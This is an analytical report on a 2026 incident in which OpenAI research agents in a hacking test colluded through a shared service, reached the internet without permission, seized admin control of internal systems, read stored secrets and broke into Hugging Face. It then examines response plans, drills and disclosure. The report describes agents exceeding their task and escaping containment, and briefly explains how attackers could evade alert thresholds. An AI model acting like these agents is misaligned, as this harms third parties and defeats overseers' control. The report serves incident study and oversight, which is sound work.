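OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release. No customer could have reported a problem with it, so the response depended on OpenAI's staff noticing the signs and passing them on. Staff had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan to follow. OpenAI published its outline on 28 May, within days of a team at the company seeing the first signs.

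### The timeline

Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The date of the conference talk comes from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from discovery |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | 55 before |
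| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 23 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that a shared service has been compromised | 15 before |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 13 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 7 before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | 4 before |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected | 3 before |
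| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 1 before |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models to the attack and informs Hugging Face | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 1 after |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk on the incident at the Black Hat security conference | 16 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 37 after |

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day. Most of the delay came earlier. About six and a half weeks passed between the first observation and the start of the break-in, and OpenAI had three chances to prevent it in that time.

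### Three warnings before the break-in

In late May, the team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board, although OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. The team also saw agents reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's published accounts do not identify the team or state whether it reported what it saw.

On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They found that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not have to stop.

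That advice is easier to understand given that models in ExploitGym are told to hack. Hacking sets off alarms, and analysts who stopped the test at every alarm would never finish it. But each agent had its own target, and the task did not include cooperating with agents in other runs or exploring OpenAI's network. Staff needed a rule to separate the behaviour they were testing from behaviour that went beyond the test. OpenAI later promised to write such rules, which suggests that staff had none.

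It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the test. "Advised" could mean that a more senior person made the decision, or that the test carried on because nobody did. The responders also did not discover that the agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. The agents used that control until their heavy traffic brought the service down on 4 July.

On 5 July, staff found unauthorised accounts and programs on the service, which showed that it had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running less than six hours after they opened a security incident, and the next day OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's vendor.

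Staff closed the known way in and kept the evidence, which would have been a good response to an ordinary computer break-in. But they let the same models use the repaired service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by early on 8 July agents were back on the internet. In its summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI concedes that when it responded, it did not yet understand what the agents' messages and internet access implied for containment.

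According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. But responders had identified that message board eight days earlier, and another team at the company had seen one in May.

OpenAI's summary makes this failure look smaller than it was. It mentions the team that noticed something in May but leaves out the alert of 27 June. The technical report mentions the alert only in a short paragraph in the body and omits it from the dated list of key events at the end. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that the warning never got beyond one internal team, when the on-call responders had investigated it.

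OpenAI does not explain who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the technical report includes none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, an outsider cannot tell whether the on-call staff made a careless decision or a sensible one based on poor information. OpenAI also had METR and Redwood Research investigate, but according to Fortune it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excludes all three warnings.

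### Why stopping the test might not have been enough

Stopping the test on 27 June would have been the safer decision for OpenAI, but it might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and fixed the flaw it had found, but the agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

The prototype had also been in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so the model was likely to try it again on a repaired system. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the hacking tests off until it understood why the agents were behaving this way. Working that out would have required someone to combine the observations from May, June and July and show them to researchers who study model behaviour.

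The restart was a more serious mistake than the decision in June, because by 5 July responders had proof of a major compromise. The tests were already interrupted, so waiting another week would have done relatively little harm.

### How OpenAI learned that its models were responsible

Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder, and published an account on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was involved. OpenAI got in touch the next day to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe.

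OpenAI could also have asked whether the attacker was one of its own models. Hugging Face had reported an attack by an AI agent, and less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its services. The connection was far from obvious, because many other people use AI agents to attack companies. But checking the logs of recent tests takes little work, and a developer could do it routinely whenever someone reports an attack of this kind.

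OpenAI's discovery began with a security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. This activity was inside OpenAI's own network and, according to the company, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the attack. Hugging Face would probably have traced it to OpenAI eventually, because its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

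On 20 July, responders examining the agents' files found login credentials for Hugging Face. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to learn that its models had attacked another company. The announcement credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems but does not mention the warnings in May, June and early July.

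### Containment and disclosure

OpenAI had blocked new runs of ExploitGym by the end of 20 July, but it took longer to stop the models themselves. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the prototype's model family was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 28 July it told the public that it had deactivated the prototype. It shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July, nine days after the discovery.

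OpenAI says that last version was little used, and there is no sign that it did any harm. But a company that needs nine days to find every version of a dangerous model on its own computers cannot rely on a plan that only tells staff to shut the model down.

Other organisations also had to wait for news. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its agents had used exposed credentials during the incident to get into four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners directly.

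Calls for a fuller account began almost at once. By 24 July, industry executives were asking for details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. The next day Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, as ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

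Thirty-seven days was a reasonable time to spend on the technical report, because investigators had to reconstruct months of activity by many agents and OpenAI had already released preliminary findings within a day. It released them even though it was unclear whether reporting law covered the unreleased model involved. Leaving the earlier warnings out of the first announcement is harder to justify, because the incident of 5 July was barely two weeks old and the company's own responders had handled it.

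### How far hindsight excuses the missed warnings

OpenAI published two versions of its main admission on the same day. It writes in the technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have" done so.

There is a good case for the milder wording. Anyone who works backwards from a disaster will find warnings, because they know which ones to look for. Staff at the time saw the same signs among many others, most of them probably harmless. Models often look for shortcuts in their tasks, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of those it has observed. It also calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack, so on-call staff had no earlier example to compare it with.

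OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts the on-call team had looked into that spring, or how many proved harmless. Those figures would help to settle how much hindsight matters in judging the decision to let the test continue on 27 June. The decision was a reasonable bet if the team had checked 200 such alerts and found them all harmless, but a poor one if it had checked only two or three.

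The restart is much harder to excuse on the grounds that the danger was clear only in hindsight. An administrator-level compromise by the company's own test agents should be alarming whether or not anyone can foresee an attack on another company. Delaying the restart would also have been a modest disruption compared with what followed. After the incident, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

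### What a drill could have exposed

OpenAI has not published a drill to compare with the real response, so what follows is inference. Several of the failures involved people and procedures, the things drills test best.

Planners could have tested for the May failure with little effort by giving a research team an invented log in which agents swap messages they should not be able to send, then waiting to see whether the security team heard about it. If no report had arrived after two days, OpenAI would have known that its researchers either did not recognise such behaviour as an incident or did not know where to report it.

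A drill based on the June alert would need more care. An analyst would receive an alarm triggered by a legitimate hacking test, along with signs that the agents had gone beyond their task. Observers would record whether the analyst could distinguish the legitimate testing from the activity outside the task, and whether anyone on call knew who could stop the test. Even a tabletop exercise might have revealed that staff had no agreed rule for handling such an alert.

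The restart is the failure an ordinary drill would most likely have missed, because many exercises end when the service is working again. A better drill would continue for another hour and have a research manager ask to resume the tests. Planners could leave a record of an earlier, related alert in the company's files and see whether anyone looked for it before agreeing to the request. They could have derived this scenario from Mylius's hazard analysis, in which the restart would count as a control action taken too early.

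OpenAI could also have timed how long its staff needed to find and stop every version of one model, which would have tested both its records and its staff.

Drills would have done little to address the technical causes. They cannot reveal software flaws that nobody knows about, and few planners in early 2026 would have invented a scenario in which agents from separate tests organised themselves into a group. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which examine the reasoning that models write out as they work, also did not cover these tests. A list of the systems they covered would have shown that gap with less effort than a drill.

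A stronger reason to doubt that drills would have helped is that the events of May, June and early July amounted to rehearsals, and OpenAI did not learn enough from them to prevent the break-in. A company that overlooks real warnings may also ignore the findings of a drill, as Greater Manchester Police did before the arena bombing. But a drill has observers who must record what went wrong and assign each problem to someone. If somebody had done that after the alert of 27 June, the leaders would at least have had a written account of the problems on 5 July.

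### What OpenAI changed

In its August report, OpenAI acknowledges that agents can behave in ways that fit neither its safety categories nor its security categories. It is therefore centralising its incident response and adding a procedure for misaligned models to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure is meant to:

- define which behaviours staff must escalate, and how urgently, including unauthorised cooperation between agents;
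- make sure that warnings from employees, as well as automated ones, reach the right people;
- name the teams that must take part in a response;
- settle who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify others and approve a restart.

These changes closely match the failures. The first would have helped the on-call staff in June, the second the team in May, and the last whoever had to decide about restarting in July. In August, however, many of the changes were still only planned. OpenAI was still developing the severity levels and did not publish them, and its plan of action includes no rehearsals of the new procedure.

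OpenAI has also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff who receive an urgent alert may end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI is working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company tested them on the incident after improving their ability to catch this kind of behaviour. Earlier detection would not have been enough, because the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it.

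How staff respond to an alert therefore matters more, and under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, that depends largely on what counts as a false alarm. In June, responders correctly traced the alarm to a hacking test. If analysts may treat that as an innocent explanation, they could make the same decision under the new rule. OpenAI could close this gap by stating that an alert is genuine whenever an agent leaves its assigned task, whatever the task is.

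### The September pause and the November account

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The new arrangements were tested four days later, when an agent escaped through the badly configured DNS service, and the halt that followed was OpenAI's second in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*).

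The September halt was broader than the two-week pause in the summer. It covered training, testing and any use of the newest models with tools, according to the Chinese news report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026). Condon reports that the decision to halt came hours after a disclosure on 25 September, but OpenAI later said the halt began on 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped some of the work at once and widened the halt a few days later.

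The table compares the handling of three alerts. The September figures come from 吴's summary of OpenAI's own report.

| | 27 June | 19 July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the alert | Security tool | Security tool | Monitoring of model behaviour |
| Time until staff stopped the activity | They let it continue | More than 5.5 hours before they began to stop it | About 2.5 hours |
| Time until OpenAI published a technical report | 60 days | 38 days | 5 days |

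OpenAI did better in September. Staff treated a model's unexpected internet access as a reason to stop, and the company published its findings within a week. But OpenAI considered the September incident less severe than July's, and a single agent using a chatbot is much easier to investigate than a group of agents that has broken into another company. Everyone involved was also on alert after the summer. The comparison is encouraging, but staff may become less careful over time.

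On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it lacked proper safeguards and had obstructed investigations into its agents' hacking, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Two days later OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release and includes a section on incident response and disclosure.

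By then, OpenAI had automated the decision to pause work when a research model reaches the internet. Its system now pauses the work and alerts security staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Had such a system been in place in May, it would have stopped the agents' work at their first unauthorised use of the internet, provided that it detected that use. Employees can also propose that OpenAI disclose an incident publicly. If they disagree, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides.

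After an automatic pause, people still have to decide when it is safe to restart, and OpenAI got that decision wrong in July. The company will probably face it again. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that models the company had set to attack its strengthened barriers had found new routes to the internet. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

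## Why response procedures are kept confidential and what outsiders lose

OpenAI has published how long its staff took to respond in July and September 2026, but its public summary leaves out the severity levels and shutdown authority in the plan they were meant to follow. Other frontier developers have disclosed less. There are four main reasons for secrecy, and each applies to only part of the information a developer could disclose.

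| Reason | Plan's existence | Plan's contents | Drill findings | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use the details | No | Some, such as alert thresholds and contact details | Until staff fix the weakness | Until staff fix the weakness |
| Staff speak more freely in private | No | Early drafts at most | Raw notes more than the finished report | Staff interviews more than the finished account |
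| Opponents could use the findings in court | No | To some extent, because a plan sets a standard the company can fail to meet | Yes | Yes |
| Other organisations need time to fix their flaws | No | Rarely | For a limited time | For a limited time |

None of the four reasons for confidentiality justifies hiding whether a plan exists. They also give a developer little reason to hide the date and general subject of a past drill, which would let outsiders check whether the developer runs drills at all.

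### What attackers could learn

Some details of a response plan would help an attacker. If a monitor alerts staff after 20 suspicious requests from one account in an hour, an attacker who knows the threshold can send 19 an hour from each of a hundred accounts. One who knows who is on duty and how that person receives orders can phone them, pretend to be the head of security and call off the response.

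Much of the rest of a response plan would hardly help an attacker, including that the engineer on duty may stop a model without an executive's approval, or that customers will hear about an incident within a day. OpenAI has published its 30-minute rule and the 35-second limit for its shutdown switch, so it evidently considers some response times safe to disclose. Secrecy also doesn't help in emergencies that involve no adversary, such as when a developer has to withdraw an update that made a model too flattering.

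### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers decide what has to stay secret using a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883 as one of six requirements for a military cipher. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key, a piece of information that users can change quickly and easily, should have to stay secret. Many people must know the method, so it will probably leak eventually, and replacing it is slow and expensive. Making the method public also lets outside experts look for flaws before an enemy finds them.

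An AI developer could likewise divide its response plan into a method and a key. The method would include the severity levels, the job titles of the people who may stop a model, the deadlines for each step and the available containment measures. The key would include phone numbers, duty rosters, the exact settings of the monitors and the codes staff use to confirm that an order is genuine. Hundreds of employees may know the method, and some will eventually work for competitors. If a plan would fail once outsiders knew the method, the developer should fix the plan rather than rely on the method staying secret.

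The comparison with ciphers has limits because a good cipher key has too many possible values to guess, whereas an alert threshold may have only a few dozen plausible ones. An attacker can find the threshold by sending requests from throwaway accounts until the developer blocks one. Keeping the threshold secret delays the attacker, and changing it unpredictably would delay them longer.

Cryptographers also have good evidence that the best public ciphers withstand attackers who know the method, but nobody has comparable evidence for the monitors used on AI models. A developer should replace a monitor that works only while its method is secret, but publishing the method before the replacement is ready would mainly help attackers. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a better guide to designing a plan than to deciding how soon to publish every part of it.

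The principle matters most when the adversary is a model inside the company. In July, OpenAI's agents read stored passwords and keys, and a response plan on an internal website might have been no harder to reach. Hiding the plan from the public would not have kept it from those agents. Staff should assume that the model has read the plan and rely on controls that work anyway, such as a switch the model cannot reach.

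### Candour and Exercise Cygnus

Staff may hide mistakes or avoid awkward suggestions if they expect outsiders to read about them. British officials gave this reason for withholding the report on Exercise Cygnus, the 2016 influenza exercise. The case is a good test of the argument because a regulator and a public inquiry later examined what the government had withheld.

Cygnus ran for three days that October and involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and health bodies. Participants worked from their usual offices where possible and held meetings in real time. The scenario was set in the seventh week of a pandemic, when no vaccine had arrived and planners expected up to half the population to fall ill and 200,000 to 400,000 people to die.

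Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), finished in July 2017, identified 22 lessons. The agency judged the command structure sound but found the country's plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff memories of the 2009 swine flu. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could cope.

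The health department sent the report to all participants, but these included only eight local forums. According to Peters, in *Lloyd*, a story in a local government magazine, the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials kept the lessons secret from local government. The department also refused freedom of information requests for the report. The *Guardian* published a leaked copy in May 2020, during the pandemic.

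In October the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked the prime minister to approve official publication. Hancock (2020), in *Publishing the report into Exercise Cygnus*, gave the reasons for the earlier refusals. Ministers and officials needed to discuss the lessons with "complete candour". Descriptions of extreme measures could confuse and alarm people during a real pandemic. Publication would also increase pressure to release reports on other exercises, including some about deliberate attacks, where national security was at stake.

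The security argument for confidentiality is reasonable for an exercise about terrorists but weak for one about influenza, because publishing the report can't help a virus. The concern that publication would cause confusion was a stronger argument, but the leaked copy had already been public for five months.

Britain's information regulator twice examined the argument that disclosure could inhibit frank discussion. In June 2021 it ordered the health department to release two further reports on Cygnus (ICO, 2021). It accepted this risk but decided that the public interest in the reports outweighed it.

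A month later, the ICO reached the opposite result on different documents. Its *Decision notice* (2021) allowed the Cabinet Office to withhold the minutes of the simulated crisis meetings and the updates that local forums had sent in during the exercise. Participants had produced these "in the heat of battle", whereas the people who wrote the two reports had had time to reflect. The regulator reasoned that participants in an extreme scenario need to consider extreme measures, and that readers might mistake their suggestions for policy. It added that the published report already covered the issues in these records, so the public would learn little more from them.

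The same dividing line makes sense for AI developers. During a drill, an engineer should be able to propose switching off every model without the proposal ending up in the news. The company can keep the transcript private and publish a considered after-action report. But the July decision depended on the public already having such a report. Frontier developers appear to have published none, so the same reasoning would not justify withholding everything.

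The regulator was weighing competing interests and did not measure whether publication makes people less frank. Exercise Pegasus offers a little evidence. The UK held it in autumn 2025, after the Inquiry had called for exercise findings to be public, and thousands of people took part, according to the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. The prospect of publication evidently did not keep people away, though it may have made participants more guarded.

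### What publication of the Cygnus report changed

The official publication of the Cygnus report in October 2020 added almost nothing to what outsiders could already read. Campaigners said it was exactly the same as the leaked version, according to a statement from their law firm (Leigh Day, *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus Report*, 2020). A doctor who had gone to court to obtain the report dropped his case but said that questions remained (Dyer, *Report of UK’s pandemic preparedness leaves questions unanswered, says doctor*, 2020).

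The most important remaining question was what the government had done about the 22 lessons. Hancock assured the prime minister that there were "no major gaps" and saw publication partly as an "opportunity to tell a positive narrative". On the web page introducing the report, *About Exercise Cygnus*, the UK government wrote that it had accepted all the recommendations and that "actions on all 22" had been taken forward.

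The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later obtained the government's own progress table, and its *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) records that 14 of the 22 lessons were still unfinished in June 2020. The statement on the web page may be literally true, because an action can be taken forward without being completed. Hancock's assurance is harder to defend. The letter listed plans for coping with a surge of patients in hospitals and social care among work that departments had delivered, but the Inquiry found that these plans were incomplete in January 2020, when they were most needed.

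Publication came too late to improve preparations for Covid-19, but it helped change the rules for later exercises. The Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. According to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, a minister has since told Parliament that the government guarantees one major national exercise a year and will publish the findings.

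Publication has been slower than the Inquiry wanted. In *Results from pandemic exercise Pegasus* (2026), the Scottish Government refused a request for early findings because another phase was still to come in June. That is a fair reason for a short delay, since participants who had read the findings might behave differently. But the governments planned to publish the full report in the winter, and if the last phase took place on schedule, the Inquiry's three-month limit ran out in September.

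### How aviation protects the people who report

Aviation encourages frankness while keeping much less from the public. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a ridge near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge.

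United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the details to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), adds that United told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and others to report near misses. After six months it had received no reports. The pilots' union explained that its members would not confess mistakes to the body that could punish them, and proposed NASA as a neutral recipient. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976, and early on it received about 400 reports a month. The FAA had also strengthened its promise of immunity, so the change of recipient may not fully explain the increase.

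NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts read it within five working days and warn the responsible organisation if they see an urgent hazard. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter, send back the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, and destroy the original. Reports selected for further analysis go into a public database, which replaces real airports with a fictional one called ZZZ.

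The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, and it waives the fine or licence suspension only if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA had found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than 2.3 million reports and sent out over 8,150 alerts. NASA credits it with contributing to the rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. The system's overall benefit is uncertain because prevented accidents can't be counted. The reports are also a poor guide to how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to send them and NASA does not verify them.

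Still, the system shows that staff can speak freely even when an organisation publishes what it has learned. The public can learn that the instruction was confusing without knowing who misheard the controller. An AI developer could likewise publish that an analyst mistook a containment failure for a normal hacking test, without naming the analyst.

A shared reporting scheme would be harder to run for AI than for aviation. Thousands of flights resemble one another, but only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which company a report concerned. The employer might also work out which engineer on a small team had written it. The recipient could hold reports until it had several similar ones to publish together, but it would have to issue urgent warnings sooner.

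### Lawsuits and flaws in other companies' products

A candid drill report can be used against the company that wrote it. Suppose staff report in March that nobody knows who has the authority to stop a model, and in June a model does serious harm while staff argue over who can stop it. The victims' lawyers can use the March report to argue that the company knew about the problem and did not fix it.

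A company that keeps an after-action report from the public may still have to hand it over in a US lawsuit, where each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. Companies can keep some communications with their lawyers out of court, but an ordinary after-action report that engineers use to fix problems is harder to protect.

The fear of lawsuits may do more harm by discouraging companies from finding faults in the first place. A company can avoid creating awkward evidence by holding easy drills or leaving the worst findings out of the report. Legislators could reduce that incentive by limiting the use of drill findings in court, much as the FAA may not use most safety reports submitted to NASA in enforcement. They would then have to decide whether victims of a disaster could use the report of a drill that had predicted it. Without such a rule, avoiding liability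 is an understandable motive for secrecy, but the secrecy mainly benefits the company.

Flaws in other organisations' products are a better reason for confidentiality, but only for a short time. On 6 July, OpenAI told a software vendor about the flaw its agents had exploited. Publishing the technical details that day would have shown attackers how to break into other companies that used the software. Security researchers commonly give a vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

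OpenAI could have protected the vendor and still disclosed that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal service. Hugging Face, which the agents attacked the following week, would then have had a reason to contact OpenAI as soon as its investigators found the name of an OpenAI server.

Developers may have another motive for confidentiality that they are less likely to mention. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that vague plans preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A written trigger for withdrawing a model also limits what managers can do when a rival is about to overtake them. The paper does not show that any developer has kept its plan vague for this reason, but the motive would explain why companies withhold details that would be useless to an attacker.

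### Whether outsiders can tell who is prepared

The case against secrecy can be set out in four steps:

1. Outsiders can judge a developer's readiness only from evidence that the developer does not control.
2. The main evidence of readiness consists of plans, drill findings and incident records.
3. Developers keep these confidential and decide which parts to release.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a prepared developer from an unprepared one.

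Outsiders can place some trust in a company's statements about its readiness, because a company that lies may face lawsuits and lose customers. This trust is most justified when the claims are specific. Z.ai, for example, says it can roll back a model within 12 hours, and it would be embarrassed if that proved false. A general claim such as "We have an incident response plan" is almost impossible to disprove. A statement can also mislead without being a lie, as the British government's page on Cygnus did. Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

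Outsiders can learn much more from the results of an unannounced drill than from a developer's claim to have a plan. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an outsider sees a 50% chance that a developer is well prepared, and that 95% of prepared developers and 90% of unprepared ones would claim to have a plan. Hearing the claim raises the probability that the developer is prepared to only 51%. If observers instead publish good timings from an unannounced drill, which 60% of prepared developers but only 10% of unprepared ones could achieve, the probability rises to 86%. The second result holds only if the developer did not select the best of several drills.

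Real incidents can be better evidence of readiness than any drill. The Hugging Face attack taught the public more about OpenAI's readiness than all of OpenAI's policies had, and part of the evidence came from Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not control. But this evidence comes only after the damage is done, and an incident that stays inside a company has no outside victim to report it. So OpenAI may now look less prepared than a competitor that had similar failures and said nothing.

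Others object to the third step, saying that the public doesn't have to see the evidence if someone trustworthy does. Auditors, investigators and regulators can read a confidential plan and publish a conclusion. This is the best of the three objections, because such reviews could preserve legitimate secrets and still inform outsiders. But reviewers must be able to choose what they examine. OpenAI, for example, set limits that kept the early warnings out of METR and Redwood Research's investigation. Some reporting laws also keep what regulators receive confidential, so the reports inform the regulator but not the public.

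The best-prepared developers have not cast suspicion on silent rivals by publishing their own results, although one might expect them to if secrecy hides good preparation. Any developer can cite security as a reason for saying nothing, so outsiders can infer little from silence. Even an excellent drill programme finds faults, and the first company to publish a list of them would invite comparison with rivals that had published none.

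The argument holds, but more narrowly than its fourth step suggests. Outsiders can rarely tell in advance that a developer is prepared, though they can sometimes tell after a failure that it was not.

### Unprovable promises, unshared lessons and unfinished repairs

Secrecy makes some promises impossible to enforce, including OpenAI's former commitment to regular safety drills. Companies that keep such promises get no more credit than companies that break them, which weakens the incentive to spend money on drills. Announcing each drill after it takes place would solve much of this problem without revealing any findings.

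Each developer also has to learn from its own mistakes, as airlines did before 1976. If one company discovers that its staff mistake real containment failures for authorised hacking tests, the others probably have the same problem and could fix it within weeks of hearing about it.

Mengesha is more concerned about companies and agencies that must act together in a crisis without knowing one another's plans. For example, a developer might expect a cloud provider to cut off a stolen model while the provider waits for a government order. Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority, which would publish a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file how they would respond, what would trigger the response and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the filings for gaps and conflicts. Access to the filings could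 stay restricted to the organisations involved.

The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha's experimental evidence for it is indirect. In laboratory games about climate change, players stop contributing to a common defence when they don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies. Those players are uncertain about the danger, whereas a registry would reduce uncertainty about what other organisations intend to do. But the practical case for a registry doesn't depend on the games, because two plans can fail together if each assumes the other organisation will act first, and someone would have to read both plans to notice the conflict.

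Faults may also go unfixed for longer when few people know about them. The Covid-19 Inquiry listed a lack of openness as a "possible cause" of the failure to finish the work after Cygnus, and suggested that wider publication might have prompted outsiders to respond. It gave more space to other causes, including staff shortages, excessive bureaucracy and poor institutional memory. The government had moved officials to planning for a no-deal Brexit, but the Inquiry concluded that the Cygnus work would have missed its deadline anyway.

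Even in aviation, knowing about a hazard does not guarantee that it gets fixed. Before a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there, and local air traffic controllers had made recommendations. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA did not act in time.

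Publishing who must fix each fault and by when is therefore more useful than publishing only a list of faults. The Inquiry recommended this for civil emergency exercises. With that information, a journalist or member of Parliament could have counted the unfinished Cygnus lessons in 2018, when the work was due to be finished.

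## What the law requires developers to report, and to whom

No AI law in California, New York, the European Union or China requires a frontier developer to rehearse its response to an AI safety incident. All four have rules on reporting some incidents to the authorities, but the public sees little of what the authorities receive.

Most of these rules are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

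| Rules | Must there be a plan? | Must staff rehearse it? | Who receives reports? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework that covers incident response | No | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | The framework, possibly with redactions, and anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
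| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework | No | State authorities | The framework, and annual reports from a new state office |
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | Developers who sign the code must have a safety framework and a process for reporting serious incidents | No | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A summary of the framework, but not the incident reports |
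| China: AI rules and Cybersecurity Law | Yes for cybersecurity incidents; the guidelines on AI emergencies are advice | Only operators of critical infrastructure | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities | The AI rules do not require incident reports to be public |

China's Cybersecurity Law comes closest to requiring AI developers to run drills. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment networks, must write emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents and rehearse them regularly. An AI developer has this duty only if the authorities classify its systems as critical. Even then, it could comply by rehearsing for an ordinary break-in without ever practising how to stop one of its own models, because the law is about cybersecurity.

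### California's public frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its most demanding requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents".

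The law does not say how detailed the description must be. OpenAI wrote its sparse two-page outline partly to comply with SB 53.

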